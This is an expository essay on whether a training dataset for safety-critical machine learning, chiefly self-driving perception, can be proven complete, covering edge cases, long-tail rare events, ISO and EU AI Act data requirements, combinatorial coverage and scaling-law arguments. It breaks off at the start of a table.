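# Rare events and the limits of proving a training dataset complete

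## What would it mean for a training dataset to be complete?

Machine-learning components now help to run cars, trains, aircraft and medical devices. Such a component learns its behaviour from a collection of examples, called its training dataset, rather than following rules written by a programmer. Anyone arguing that the component is safe must therefore address the situations that the examples leave out. Engineers, standards bodies and lawmakers often say that the dataset should be complete. The word has several meanings, and a dataset can be complete in one sense while having serious gaps in another.

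In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes how his team tested an early perception system for self-driving cars, the software that uses sensor data to identify what is around the vehicle. They found that it had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Apparently its developers had not trained it in rain or in construction zones, where people wear yellow. Without examples of raincoats or high-visibility vests, such a system treats anything yellow as a road sign.

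Nothing in that system had broken. During training, a developer gives a model many images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, a little at a time, until its outputs agree with the marks. The model learns whatever patterns separate pedestrians from everything else in those images. If almost every patch of yellow is on a sign, the rule "yellow means sign" reduces the error, and no image causes the algorithm to correct it.

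Testing would not necessarily have exposed the problem. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual division of data into a training set, a development set for tuning the model, and a test set that developers keep apart for the final evaluation. If consecutive frames of one video are split between the training and test sets, the model can score well on scenes it has in effect already seen. But even properly separated sets can all have the same gap. If a team records only on dry days, its test set will also contain only dry days, and a good score won't show how the model performs in rain.

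### Edge cases, long tails and operating limits

For a learned system, an edge case is a situation that is missing from the training data or too rare there for the system to have learned it reliably. Something common in the world can therefore be an edge case, such as a yellow raincoat, or a heavy parka if the data were recorded only in summer. Koopman goes further and counts every mistake made without an equipment defect as an encounter with an edge case. That definition seems too broad, because wrong labels or a poorly chosen model can also cause mistakes in situations that the data cover well. If those mistakes count too, the term no longer helps anyone find gaps in the data.

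A corner case is an edge case that comes from an unusual combination of conditions, each of which may be ordinary. Suppose a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign. The car should stop, let the person cross, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole instead, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent driving dataset contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, and the two scenes differ in whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

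Engineers also call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data the model trained on. Such inputs need not be extreme. In Koopman's example, the data form two clusters, dry roads and wet roads. A frozen road lies far outside both, but a damp road after the rain has stopped lies between them, and the model may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet.

Rarity is different from strangeness. A driving dataset can come from exactly the right roads and still lack events that belong there, because they are rare. Koopman compares this to studying lottery payouts from a sample of a million Powerball tickets. The odds of winning the grand prize are 1 in 292,201,338, so the sample has only about a 0.3% chance of containing a grand-prize ticket. A distribution has a long tail, or heavy tail, when it includes very many kinds of rare events whose combined probability is too large to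 ignore.

Developers limit the problem by restricting the system to an operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, places) in which it is designed to operate. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, give the example of a hands-off driving feature restricted to divided highways with clear lane markings and moderate speeds. A dataset for that feature can omit most of what happens on a residential street. But the car's perception software must still recognise whether the car is inside the ODD. If it wrongly classifies a road as inside, the driver may let go of the wheel on a road that needs a human to steer. The dataset therefore also needs examples from the boundary of the ODD.

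Within an operational design domain, a scenario is one concrete course of events, such as a van pulling into a particular lane at a particular distance and speed. A scenario category, such as "cut-in", groups similar scenarios. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developers have applied all their safety measures. The claims a safety case can support about its data depend on which sense of completeness it uses.

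### Three meanings of "complete"

In ordinary data management, a dataset is complete when its records have no blank fields. In a complete image dataset, for example, each image has a label, time stamp, location and weather tag. A program can check this by counting blank fields. The check is useful because a developer can't count the night images accurately if some lack a time stamp. But it can't detect situations that were never recorded, so the dry-weather pedestrian dataset could pass.

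Relative completeness means that the dataset contains every item on a stated list. The list might come from the ODD and include dry and wet roads, day and night, and city streets and highways. This can also be checked, once someone has decided how many examples of each item are enough, since a single night image hardly covers night. They must also decide whether the list consists of single conditions or combinations of them. Ten attributes with four possible values each make a list of 40 values but 1,048,576 combinations. A dataset could include all 40 values and still miss nearly all the combinations, including the hand-held stop sign.

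Absolute completeness is the property of containing every condition that could matter in operation, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

We can express the difference between relative and absolute completeness using three sets. Let D be the set of conditions for which the dataset has enough examples, L the stated list of conditions, and W the set of all conditions that could matter.

- Relative completeness: L ⊆ D (everything on the list is in the data).
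- Absolute completeness: W ⊆ D (everything that could matter is in the data).

Relative completeness guarantees absolute completeness only if W ⊆ L, that is, if the list leaves nothing out. In the pedestrian example, if the list had included "rain", the recording vehicles would have gone out on wet days and probably met some yellow coats. Checking the data against a list that included "colour of clothing" would have revealed the gap directly. With neither item on the list, the dataset would have passed the check. Proving a dataset complete in this way therefore requires proving that the list is complete, which nobody can do for such a list in an open world.

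### What the official texts ask for

The main document for cars is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800. ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, and PAS stands for "publicly available specification". The document applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. Its clause on data covers a dataset's life cycle, from safety analysis and requirements through design, implementation, verification and validation to maintenance.

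Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm list nine dataset safety properties from the specification: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. The video-frame example violates independence, the separation between datasets. As Abbaspour and colleagues paraphrase it, completeness means that every required data element, including metadata, has its value, and that the data cover the defined input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible perturbations of the data. Their examples of incomplete datasets are one with only a few images of obstacles at close range and one with no night images for a system that will drive at night.

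The part about data elements means that no fields are blank. The part about coverage is relative to the ODD, which is what they mean by the "defined input space" and which somebody has to write down. "Safety-critical scenarios" could have an absolute meaning if it included scenarios that nobody has identified. In their account, however, dataset requirements come from safety analyses repeated throughout the dataset's life, so the phrase covers only the scenarios those analyses have identified so far. Both of their examples fit this reading, since each gap is found by comparing the data with a stated need. The specification's stated aim is similarly limited, since ISO describes it as support for a claim of "the absence of unreasonable risk", which is weaker than a claim that there are no gaps.

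The European Union softened its demand for complete data while drafting the AI Act, its general law on AI systems. Article 10(3) of the European Commission's 2021 draft stated that training, validation and testing data sets for high-risk systems "shall be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". No provider could show that its data were complete in the literal sense. While the bill was before the European Parliament, the law firm Baker Botts summarised a softer version, which asked for data as complete as possible in view of the intended purpose. The text now in force, as given on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, still asks for relevant data, but the data need only be "sufficiently representative". Providers must avoid errors and gaps "to the best extent possible", and they judge completeness against what the system is intended to do.

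Completeness in the final text thus has two limits, one of effort and one of purpose. The limit of purpose gives the provider some control over the standard, because the Act defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies, including its context and conditions (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* reproduces the definition alongside the rules on scope). Much like an ODD, the intended purpose limits the conditions that the data must cover, so the duty is one of relative completeness. Article 10(4) restricts the provider's control by requiring providers to take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use. Article 10(2)(h) also requires them to identify data gaps that prevent compliance and to work out how to address them, which suggests that the drafters did not expect datasets without gaps.

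Practical guidance sometimes omits the qualifications. *Data quality*, an engineering guide to the Act, lists "complete" as a requirement of Article 10(3) without qualifying it. The first technique it recommends is to detect and handle missing or incomplete data, which is close to the no-blank-fields sense. The Commission's short summary of Article 10, which has no legal force, doesn't mention completeness. A company could follow either document carefully without checking whether its pedestrian images include rain.

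### When the European duties apply, and to whom

No provider has to comply with Article 10 yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards that providers need were late. The rules will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Units of a type and model already lawfully on the market by then will have a grace period for as long as the design does not change significantly.

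More importantly, Article 10 will not directly bind road vehicles. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* divides the product laws into two groups. Section A includes medical devices, and Article 10 will apply to high-risk AI in them, although the Commission may limit specific duties where the sector's own law protects people equally well. Section B includes motor vehicles, railways, unmanned aircraft and, since the 2026 amendment, machinery. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, and Article 10 is not one of them.

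The high-risk requirements affect cars indirectly. Under the European Commission's *Article 109* text, they "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts certain detailed rules under Regulation 2019/2144, the EU's vehicle safety law, for AI systems that serve as safety components. Carmakers will have a duty of data completeness by this route only if the Commission writes one into the vehicle rules, and the phrase "taken into account" leaves it room to use different wording.

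### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, which is older than ISO/PAS 8800, starts from hazards. It deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise without any fault because the intended function is not good enough for a situation. The yellow-clothing failure is one example. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that the standard sorts the scenarios inside an ODD into four areas. The yellow-raincoat case can move through several of them.

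| Area | Scenarios | A pedestrian in a yellow raincoat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | After retraining, once tests show that the detector finds the person |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | After the team discovers the failure |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Before anyone notices the failure |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | If the detector had coped all along and nobody had checked |

"Known" here describes what the developers know, which overlaps only partly with what the dataset contains. A team may know about a scenario but have no recordings of it, or have recordings of an odd event that nobody has looked at. Every engineer on the project had presumably seen a raincoat, but they did not know that it would defeat their detector. Area 3 therefore includes both freak events and everyday things whose effect on the system nobody has noticed. A brainstorming session about strange situations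 would miss the everyday things.

According to Patel and colleagues, the standard aims to evaluate and reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. It requires developers to compare the residual risk with an acceptance criterion, not to empty Area 3, which is roughly what absolute completeness would require. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues name several principles behind such criteria, including that the automated function should be no riskier than a competent human driver and that its safety benefits should outweigh any new risks. Developers can at least test the scenarios they have written down for Area 2, but for Area 3 they have to bound the risk from scenarios nobody has listed.

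## Why can completeness not be proven in an open world?

An open world, or open context, is an operating environment that nobody can describe completely in advance. Public roads are the standard example. The argument that nobody can prove a dataset complete for such an environment uses the same two sets as before. W is the set of all conditions that could matter, and D is the set of conditions for which the dataset has enough examples.

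1. A dataset is absolutely complete only if W ⊆ D.
2. To prove this, someone must either check the conditions in W one by one or compare the data with a list that they know to contain all of W.
3. Nobody can check the conditions one by one, because a dataset is finite and the conditions on public roads have no known end.
4. Nobody can show that a list contains all of W, because nobody knows every attribute of the world that can change what the system should do or how well it does it.
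5. So nobody can prove that the dataset is absolutely complete.

A dataset could contain everything that matters even if nobody can prove that it does. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, suggest recording in varied real conditions so that the data include details nobody specified. Someone could also estimate how much the data miss, but an estimate would not prove completeness, so it does not refute the second premise.

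Premises 3 and 4 support two arguments that are easy to confuse. The logical form, from premise 3, is that no finite sample proves a claim about all cases. The specification form, from premise 4, is that nobody has a closed list of the attributes that matter.

### The logical form proves too much

A detector that has found the pedestrian in a million recordings may still miss the next one. Likewise, testing a sample of bolts doesn't prove that every bolt in the batch will hold, yet people still rely on bridges. Almost every empirical claim has this limit, so the limit alone is no more reason to distrust a driving dataset than to distrust the other claims. It also applies equally to careful and careless datasets, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

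Safety researchers concede part of this objection. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) write that complex systems generally make it hard to match a specification to what people want, though they think it is far harder in an unpredictable environment. Abrecht and colleagues say that unknown influences pose risks for any automated driving system, whether or not it uses neural networks.

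The logical form also does not account for the fact that finite data can cover infinitely many cases. There are infinitely many speeds between 50 and 60 km/h, but a few brake tests cover the whole range because stopping distance changes smoothly with speed. Each test stands for a class of similar situations, and engineers can define the class because they know what affects braking. A finite dataset therefore fails to cover an infinite world only when nobody knows which differences between situations are safe to ignore, which is the problem in premise 4.

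### The missing list

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard on hazards from malfunctions, assumes that engineers can specify a component's safety requirements completely and then check each stage of the design against them. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) raises the question of what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Nobody has written one, which is a large part of why developers train perception software on examples. The examples can't replace a specification, because a specification covers every input of a certain kind, possibly infinitely many, while a training set covers only the inputs in it.

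Poddey, Brade and colleagues, all at the engineering company Bosch, give the fullest account of the problem in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019). They describe an open context as having infinitely many characteristics, interactions and effects, which nobody can state in a formally complete way. An open context also changes over time, so even a finished list would become outdated. They assert without proof that the number is infinite, but the argument doesn't depend on that claim, since premise 4 requires only that nobody can tell when the list is finished.

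They argue more persuasively that the contents of the list depend on the system. Metal structures may matter to a car that uses radar. Heat radiation probably doesn't matter unless it can affect one of the car's sensors. So nobody can write the list by studying roads alone. They also have to know how the particular system reacts to the world, and with a learned system, that is what they are trying to find out. Clothing colour belonged on the list for Koopman's early perception system because of what the detector had learned about yellow, but it might not have mattered for another detector.

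Testing doesn't solve this, because testers usually share the designers' understanding of the world. If that understanding omits clothing colour, so will the data requirements and the test plan. The system then passes, which seems to confirm that the understanding was right. Poddey and colleagues call this a misleading argument and consider it worse than having no evidence. They imagine an omniscient observer who could classify every combination of purpose, environment and design as acceptable or unacceptable. If developers had that classification, they would only have to check their system against it. Without it, Poddey and colleagues settle for a system free of unreasonable risk rather than a perfect one.

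Burton and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its written specification states. The gap comes from the open environment, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. A human driver can use judgement where a description of good driving is incomplete, but without a driver, somebody has to supply the missing parts in advance. With machine learning, no one has to write the behaviour down, but the developers must still show that the learned behaviour is what they intended, and they have no complete statement of that intention to compare it with.

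Adding detail does not make the list of relevant properties both complete and short enough to use. Abrecht and colleagues consider a single intersection. A description for planning software might include the lanes, signs, traffic lights and road users. A description for a camera-based component must also cover the lighting, the weather, and the colours and textures of objects. The list is complete only at the level of pixels. A one-megapixel colour image with 256 levels in each of three channels can take 256^3,000,000 values, a finite number with more than seven million digits. Any list short enough to use must describe the world in terms such as "pedestrian" and "wet road", and they write that finding all the relevant properties at that level is practically impossible.

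### Unknowns that more data do not reduce

*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) uses the term "ontological uncertainty" for the possibility that something relevant is entirely absent from a model. In its example, an observer models a universe with two planets by recording how often each planet appears in each region of space. The model gives only probabilities for where a planet is at a given moment, which is aleatory uncertainty, or randomness. The observer has estimated those probabilities from a limited number of sightings, so they are slightly wrong. This is epistemic uncertainty, and it shrinks with every new sighting. Then the planets start to move in ways the model can't explain, because there is a third planet that is missing from the model.

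In a pedestrian dataset, whether the next person wears yellow is an aleatory uncertainty. The proportion of people who wear yellow is an epistemic uncertainty, which more recordings will reduce. If nobody has considered that clothing colour could matter, the uncertainty is ontological. More recordings may well include yellow coats, but the team won't count them, so nobody will notice how many there are.

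Gansch and Adee admit that the boundary between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred, and suggest surprise as a rough test for telling the two apart. They hold that ontological uncertainty can never be completely disregarded in an open context. They want the safety case to show that the developers have addressed it, which is a weaker and more sensible requirement than proving it absent.

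### Thirty yes-or-no conditions

Suppose someone did have a closed list of only 30 yes-or-no conditions, such as rain or no rain, night or day, and a pedestrian present or absent. There would be 2^30 = 1,073,741,824 combinations. Recording each for ten seconds, without a break, would take about 340 years.

Koopman's fixed and hand-held stop signs show that conditions don't always affect driving separately. If they did, hardly any of these combinations would matter. He gives more examples from outside schools. A crossing guard's stop paddle means "stay stopped" only when the guard holds it out, not when it hangs at the guard's side. Similarly, the stop sign on a school bus applies when it is extended but not when it is folded back. He also wonders how a car will interpret a large stop sign printed on a student's T-shirt.

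Software testers can reasonably argue that they don't need to try all the billion combinations, because most failures depend on only a few conditions at once. *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, 2023) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied 15 years of medical-device recalls and found that 65% of the software faults involved a single factor and 96% involved at most two. Faults in web browsers, servers and databases were more complicated, but no failure in any of the kinds of software studied involved more than six factors.

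If only pairs of conditions mattered, far fewer than the billion combinations would need testing. Thirty conditions form 435 pairs, and each pair has four possible settings, which makes 1,740 settings to cover. Each test covers 435 of them. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives the exact minimum number of tests as the smallest n for which the binomial coefficient C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) is at least the number of conditions. The coefficient is C(6, 4) = 15 for n = 7 and C(7, 4) = 35 for n = 8, so the minimum for 30 conditions is eight tests.

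In the first of the eight tests, every condition is "no". Across the other seven, each condition is "yes" exactly four times, and no two conditions have the same pattern. There are 35 such patterns, enough for the 30 conditions. Any two conditions have eight "yes" entries between them across these seven tests, so both are "yes" in at least one test. Their patterns differ but have the same number of "yes" entries, so each is "yes" in some test where the other is "no". Both are "no" in the first test.

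Covering every pair of conditions can miss the stop sign case, which combines three: a stop sign is present, a person has a hand on the pole, and the pole is loose. Eight tests can include every pair of these and still never include all three together. Covering every triple of 30 conditions takes at least 16 tests, by an inequality that Lawrence and colleagues give, which is still a small number. For combinations of any fixed size, the minimum number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of conditions. So if only small combinations matter, the billion possible combinations of all 30 conditions are not a serious obstacle.

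It is less clear for neural networks than for conventional software that combinations of a few factors are all that matter. *TestifAI* (2026) describes this idea as an assumption of combinatorial testing, and Kuhn lists whether it holds for autonomous systems as an open research question. His fault counts come from conventional software, in which a programmer may write a rule such as "if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300". A network blends all its inputs, so its failures need not depend on only a few of them. Training also takes more examples than testing, since one test can be enough to expose a faulty rule but a network won't learn much from eight images.

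Counting feature pairs can still show something about a dataset that its size does not. Kuhn describes two sets of satellite images used to train models to spot aircraft, 21,151 from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. A model trained on the southern set did worse when applied to the north, but a model trained on the northern set had no such drop in the south. The researchers described each image by 12 features, with three ranges for each. About 12% of the feature pairs in the northern set were missing from the southern one, but only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern, so the smaller set was the more complete. This is one comparison, and Kuhn says the link between such counts and accuracy needs much more study.

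None of this helps with an attribute that isn't on the list. The tests have a column only for each listed condition, so if clothing colour isn't listed, all eight tests could feature people in grey coats and pair coverage would still be 100%. The low-order objection is a strong reply to the argument about the number of combinations, but it does not weaken premise 4.

### Does a restricted domain make the world finite?

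A car doesn't have to drive outside its ODD, but an ODD restricts only the attributes it specifies, such as road type, weather and speed. Everything else can still vary inside the boundary. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation, even though the paper is about testing systems against an ODD.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a robotaxi that was following a long bus with a pivot in the middle. It tracked the front half of the bus, ignored the back half, and drove into it. Any description of city streets would include buses, and a dataset could contain thousands of them, but the detail that mattered here was the pivot. Excluding city streets from the ODD would have avoided the problem, but it would also have severely limited where the robotaxi could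 operate.

Restricting how and where a system operates does help. Gansch and Adee class this as prevention, which they would try before other measures but don't expect to be enough in an open context. Burton and colleagues give as examples a system that drives only on certain stretches of highway, in limited weather and without overtaking, and one confined to mapped parts of a city. Each restriction removes some function that people wanted, so a developer can't keep adding them.

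Someone also has to enforce the boundary. Pilots are supposed to avoid extreme weather, and drivers can decide not to use a feature on the wrong road. Koopman and Widen point out that a vehicle without a driver must do this itself, for instance when a downpour arrives on a day with a sunny forecast. To detect that it has left its ODD, the vehicle must recognise conditions outside it, and these cannot all be listed in advance. This is particularly hard for a learned system, because its training may never have captured the attribute that should warn it. Koopman and Widen conclude that safety work cannot assume a fully characterised environment, even with an ODD.

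### Does a model have to see every case?

Another objection is to the first premise. A good model generalises, meaning it handles inputs it has never seen, so for many conditions "enough examples" may be none. Abrecht and colleagues agree that a network may be right about something new. It may also be wrong without causing harm. For example, a car still stops if it mistakes an unfamiliar sign that requires it to stop for a different sign with the same requirement.

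This objection refutes the view that a system needs a complete dataset to be safe. Koopman doesn't hold that view either. He asks whether developers can catch enough edge cases to make the residual risk acceptable. The risk from the cases they miss depends on the tail of the distribution. But the objection doesn't prove completeness, because it replaces a claim about the data with a claim that the model generalises correctly to everything in W, which itself needs proof.

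Learning theory can't be used to prove that a training dataset is complete. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, explains that the theory's guarantees are statistical and hold only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. If the system operates mainly in a region that the data cover poorly, its errors can be arbitrarily large.

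Dietterich proposes checking the model between its training examples instead. Take two neighbouring examples, x₁ and x₂, and blend them in proportions α and 1 − α. Then compare the network's output f for the blend with the same blend of its outputs for the two examples, and find the largest difference:

max over 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 of | f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)] |

If this maximum is small, the network behaves smoothly between the two points. Dietterich suggests the idea as a thesis topic and warns that existing methods for computing the maximum may not scale. The blending also has to use meaningful quantities, such as the positions and speeds of vehicles, because averaging two street photographs doesn't produce a photograph of a street. Someone must choose those quantities, and the check can't explore any that are left out. Smoothness isn't always desirable either, since the right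 response to a stop sign changes abruptly if a person is holding the pole.

### Warehouses, metro lines and other closed settings

These objections do not refute the specification form. The logical form is also true, but it applies to bolts as much as to driving data. Unlike the logical form, the specification form depends on the setting, so it may fail in some settings.

Completeness can be proven for a controller that reads ten on-off switches and responds only to their current positions. It has 1,024 possible inputs, so a dataset can contain all of them, and a short program can confirm that it does. The logical form of the argument against proving completeness also fails here, because the sample is the whole population.

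Aircraft collision avoidance is a more realistic case. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) examines neural networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid another, using simulated near-collisions as data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to demonstrate that their data are complete, which Stefani and colleagues interpret as covering pairwise combinations of operational design domain (ODD) parameters. This demand is reasonable because engineers decide which quantities the network receives, so the list of inputs is closed by design. However, the researchers found that EASA's guidance leaves open how to measure completeness, and the list of things that can happen in flight is not closed. For example, if a sensor reports the other aircraft in the wrong place, the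 network may give bad advice even in a situation that its data cover perfectly.

The owner of a fenced warehouse can enforce a list of conditions by locking the gate, fixing the lighting and allowing only certain kinds of pallet. A metro operator with a sealed tunnel and platform-edge doors has similar powers. Premise 4 is weaker here, and part of the burden of proof shifts from the dataset to these controls. The rest depends on what the machine senses. A warehouse vehicle that senses only its position on a track and whether something is blocking a light beam is close to the case of the ten switches. If it has to interpret camera images, a sheet of torn plastic wrap on the floor or a puddle under a leaking roof can put it back in an open world, even with the gate locked.

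## Can rare events be eliminated by collecting more data?

Nobody can list every condition a vehicle might meet on public roads, so the obvious response to rare events is to keep driving until no new surprises appear. Engineers add each surprise to the training data, retrain the model and deploy it again. How well this works depends on how many kinds of surprise there are and how rare each one is.

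### Two systems with the same surprise rate

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary driving systems that each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles. The first faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Both systems drive a billion miles, and engineers permanently fix each kind the first time they see it.

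If a kind turns up once every m miles on average, the chance of not meeting it in D miles is about e^(−D/m). For the first system, D/m is 10 and e^(−10) is about 0.00005, so the engineers will almost certainly have seen and fixed all 100 kinds. For the second, D/m is 0.01 and e^(−0.01) is about 0.99, so about 99% of the kinds have not been seen. The second team has fixed about 995 kinds, nearly ten times as many as the first team, but its system has improved only from 1 million to 1.01 million miles per surprise. Halving the second system's surprise rate would take about 69 billion miles and 50,000 fixes.

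Koopman calls this the heavy-tail ceiling. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he warned that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving and fixing each failure. The ceiling is practical, since every kind of rare event in the example would eventually occur.

The example is simpler than a real tail because all the kinds within each system are equally rare. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives the unmastered share after D samples from K equally likely kinds as e^(−D/K). If the kinds instead follow a Zipf distribution, in which the probability of the k-th most common kind is proportional to a power of 1/k, the unmastered share falls as a power of D. A team then makes quick progress on the common kinds and slows down on the rarer ones.

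Koopman's arithmetic also assumes that every fix works. Koopman has since written that retraining may fail, citing a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. On the other hand, the arithmetic assumes that each fix cures only one kind. If each fix in the second system also cured 999 related kinds, the system would behave as if it had 100 kinds, and a billion miles would nearly cure it. The effective number of kinds therefore depends both on how well the model generalises and on what happens on the road.

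### The curse of rarity

Even when a rare event is in the data, the model may learn very little from it. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, attribute this to how neural networks learn. At each training step, an algorithm uses a batch of examples to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's internal numbers. If only the safety-critical examples contain useful information, the ordinary ones mostly add noise to that estimate.

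Liu and Feng define the rarity r of critical events as −log₁₀ of their probability, so events that make up one example in a million have a rarity of 6. They then compare a gradient estimate that uses every example in the batch with one that sets the contribution of the ordinary examples to zero. Both are correct on average, but the variance of the first is at least 10^r times that of the second. For one-in-a-million events, the first estimate would need a batch about a million times larger to be equally precise.

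The result assumes that the gradients from ordinary examples average out to zero and that their squares are, on average, as large as those from critical examples. Liu and Feng say the second assumption is most plausible at the beginning of training. Later, a model that has mastered ordinary driving might get almost no gradient from it, leaving little noise to hide the rare examples.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that even a short list of dangerous events is hard to learn from if all of them are rare, so the problem does not depend on the shape of the tail. In driving, ordinary examples often outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for unbalanced data usually cope with ratios below a thousand to one. The shortage gets worse as cars become safer, because there are fewer critical events to learn from. Liu and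 Feng estimate that a fleet as safe as human drivers would record one fatal crash per 100 million miles. They advise including near misses as well as crashes in the data, so that the model can also learn from crashes that were avoided.

Collecting more rare-event data is only one of three proposed remedies. Another is to make models better at generalising and reasoning, since people typically learn to drive with under 100 hours of training. The third is to make critical events less frequent, for example through defensive driving or sensors built into the road.

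### Why ordinary driving keeps adding noise

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) of Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, argue that ordinary driving keeps adding noise to training even after a model has mastered it. A driver can often choose safely between slowing down and keeping the same speed, but a recording shows only one choice. If a model correctly gives each option a probability of 50%, training still pushes it towards the one the driver chose. These pushes cancel out on average but continue for as long as the model trains.

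Their analysis uses a small artificial problem. Nine-tenths of the examples are of one common type that has two equally correct labels. The rest belong to many rare kinds, each with a single correct label. A network with one hidden layer learns from one example at a time. Let p be the probability of a particular rare kind, T the number of training steps and d the number of dimensions of the input. Leaving out constant factors, the argument goes as follows:

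1. The rare kind appears about pT times and always pushes the network in the same useful direction, so the signal is pT.
2. The common examples push at random. After T random steps the total displacement is about √T, and only about 1/√d of each push lies in the direction that matters for the rare kind. The noise is therefore √(T/d).
3. The signal-to-noise ratio is pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td).
4. Reliable learning needs a ratio of at least about 1, so T must be at least 1/(dp²).

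A kind that is half as common therefore needs four times as many steps. When p is one in a million and d is 1,000, the network needs a billion steps, during which the rare kind appears 1,000 times. The kind first appears after about 1/p steps, here a million. The noise requires more steps than that only when p is smaller than 1/d.

To calculate how quickly more data helps, suppose the i-th most common kind of rare event has a probability proportional to i^(−β), with β greater than 1. A smaller β means a heavier tail.

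5. Once the network has learned every kind commoner than the i-th, its remaining error ε is the total probability of the others, which is about i^(1−β).
6. Solving for i gives ε^(−1/(β−1)), so the probability of the i-th kind is about ε^(β/(β−1)).
7. Substituting this for p in step 4 shows that T must be at least 1/(d · ε^(2β/(β−1))).
8. The error therefore falls no faster than T^(−(β−1)/(2β)).

The exponent is 1/4 for β = 2 and 0.1 for β = 1.25, and it approaches zero as β approaches 1. Much of the slowness comes from the ambiguous labels. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) analyses a Zipf tail without them, and in the same notation its exponent is (β−1)/β, which is twice as large. At β = 1.25, cutting the error a hundredfold takes 10^10 times as much data without ambiguous labels and 10^20 times as much with them.

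The most important assumption is that learning some rare kinds doesn't help with the others. Their labels can be arbitrary, so a network that has learned 1,000 of them is no more likely to label the next one correctly. This assumption may not hold for driving, where a car that has learned to brake for deer may well brake for a moose.

The noise estimate also assumes that common examples keep changing the hidden units that handle rare ones. In the ideal solution given in the appendix, those units are off for common examples and so receive no updates from them. The estimate therefore applies to a network that has not yet learned to separate common examples from rare ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture, but don't prove, that deeper networks would do even worse.

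The result applies to one training method, trained on examples in their natural proportions, so they overstate it by calling it a fundamental information-theoretic limit. Giving rare kinds of examples a larger share of the data raises p, and Mobileye's own system for mining and generating rare scenes relies on this.

### The exponent from language models

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support their analysis with evidence from language models, writing that under the "Chinchilla law" error falls as T^(−α), where T is the amount of data and α is below 0.1. At α = 0.1, reducing the error from 10^(−2) to 10^(−4) would take 100^10 = 10^20 times more data. Their companion post, *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), gives a figure of 10^40 for reducing it to 10^(−6).

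The Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), does not give such a small exponent. It fits the loss L, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, as

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of pieces of text it trains on. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents are 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, even further from 0.1.

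The figure below 0.1 matches *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which reported exponents of 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters. Its formula has no constant term, whereas the Chinchilla formula has a floor of 1.69 that no amount of data can remove. This probably explains much of the difference in exponents. For a model of unlimited size trained on 10 billion pieces of text, the Chinchilla formula gives a loss of about 2.3, and more data can remove only about 0.6 of that. A curve without a floor, fitted near that point, would have an exponent of about 0.07.

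The choice of exponent makes an enormous difference to the estimates:

| Exponent for data | Source | Data needed for 100 times less error | Data needed for 10,000 times less error |
|---|---|---|---|
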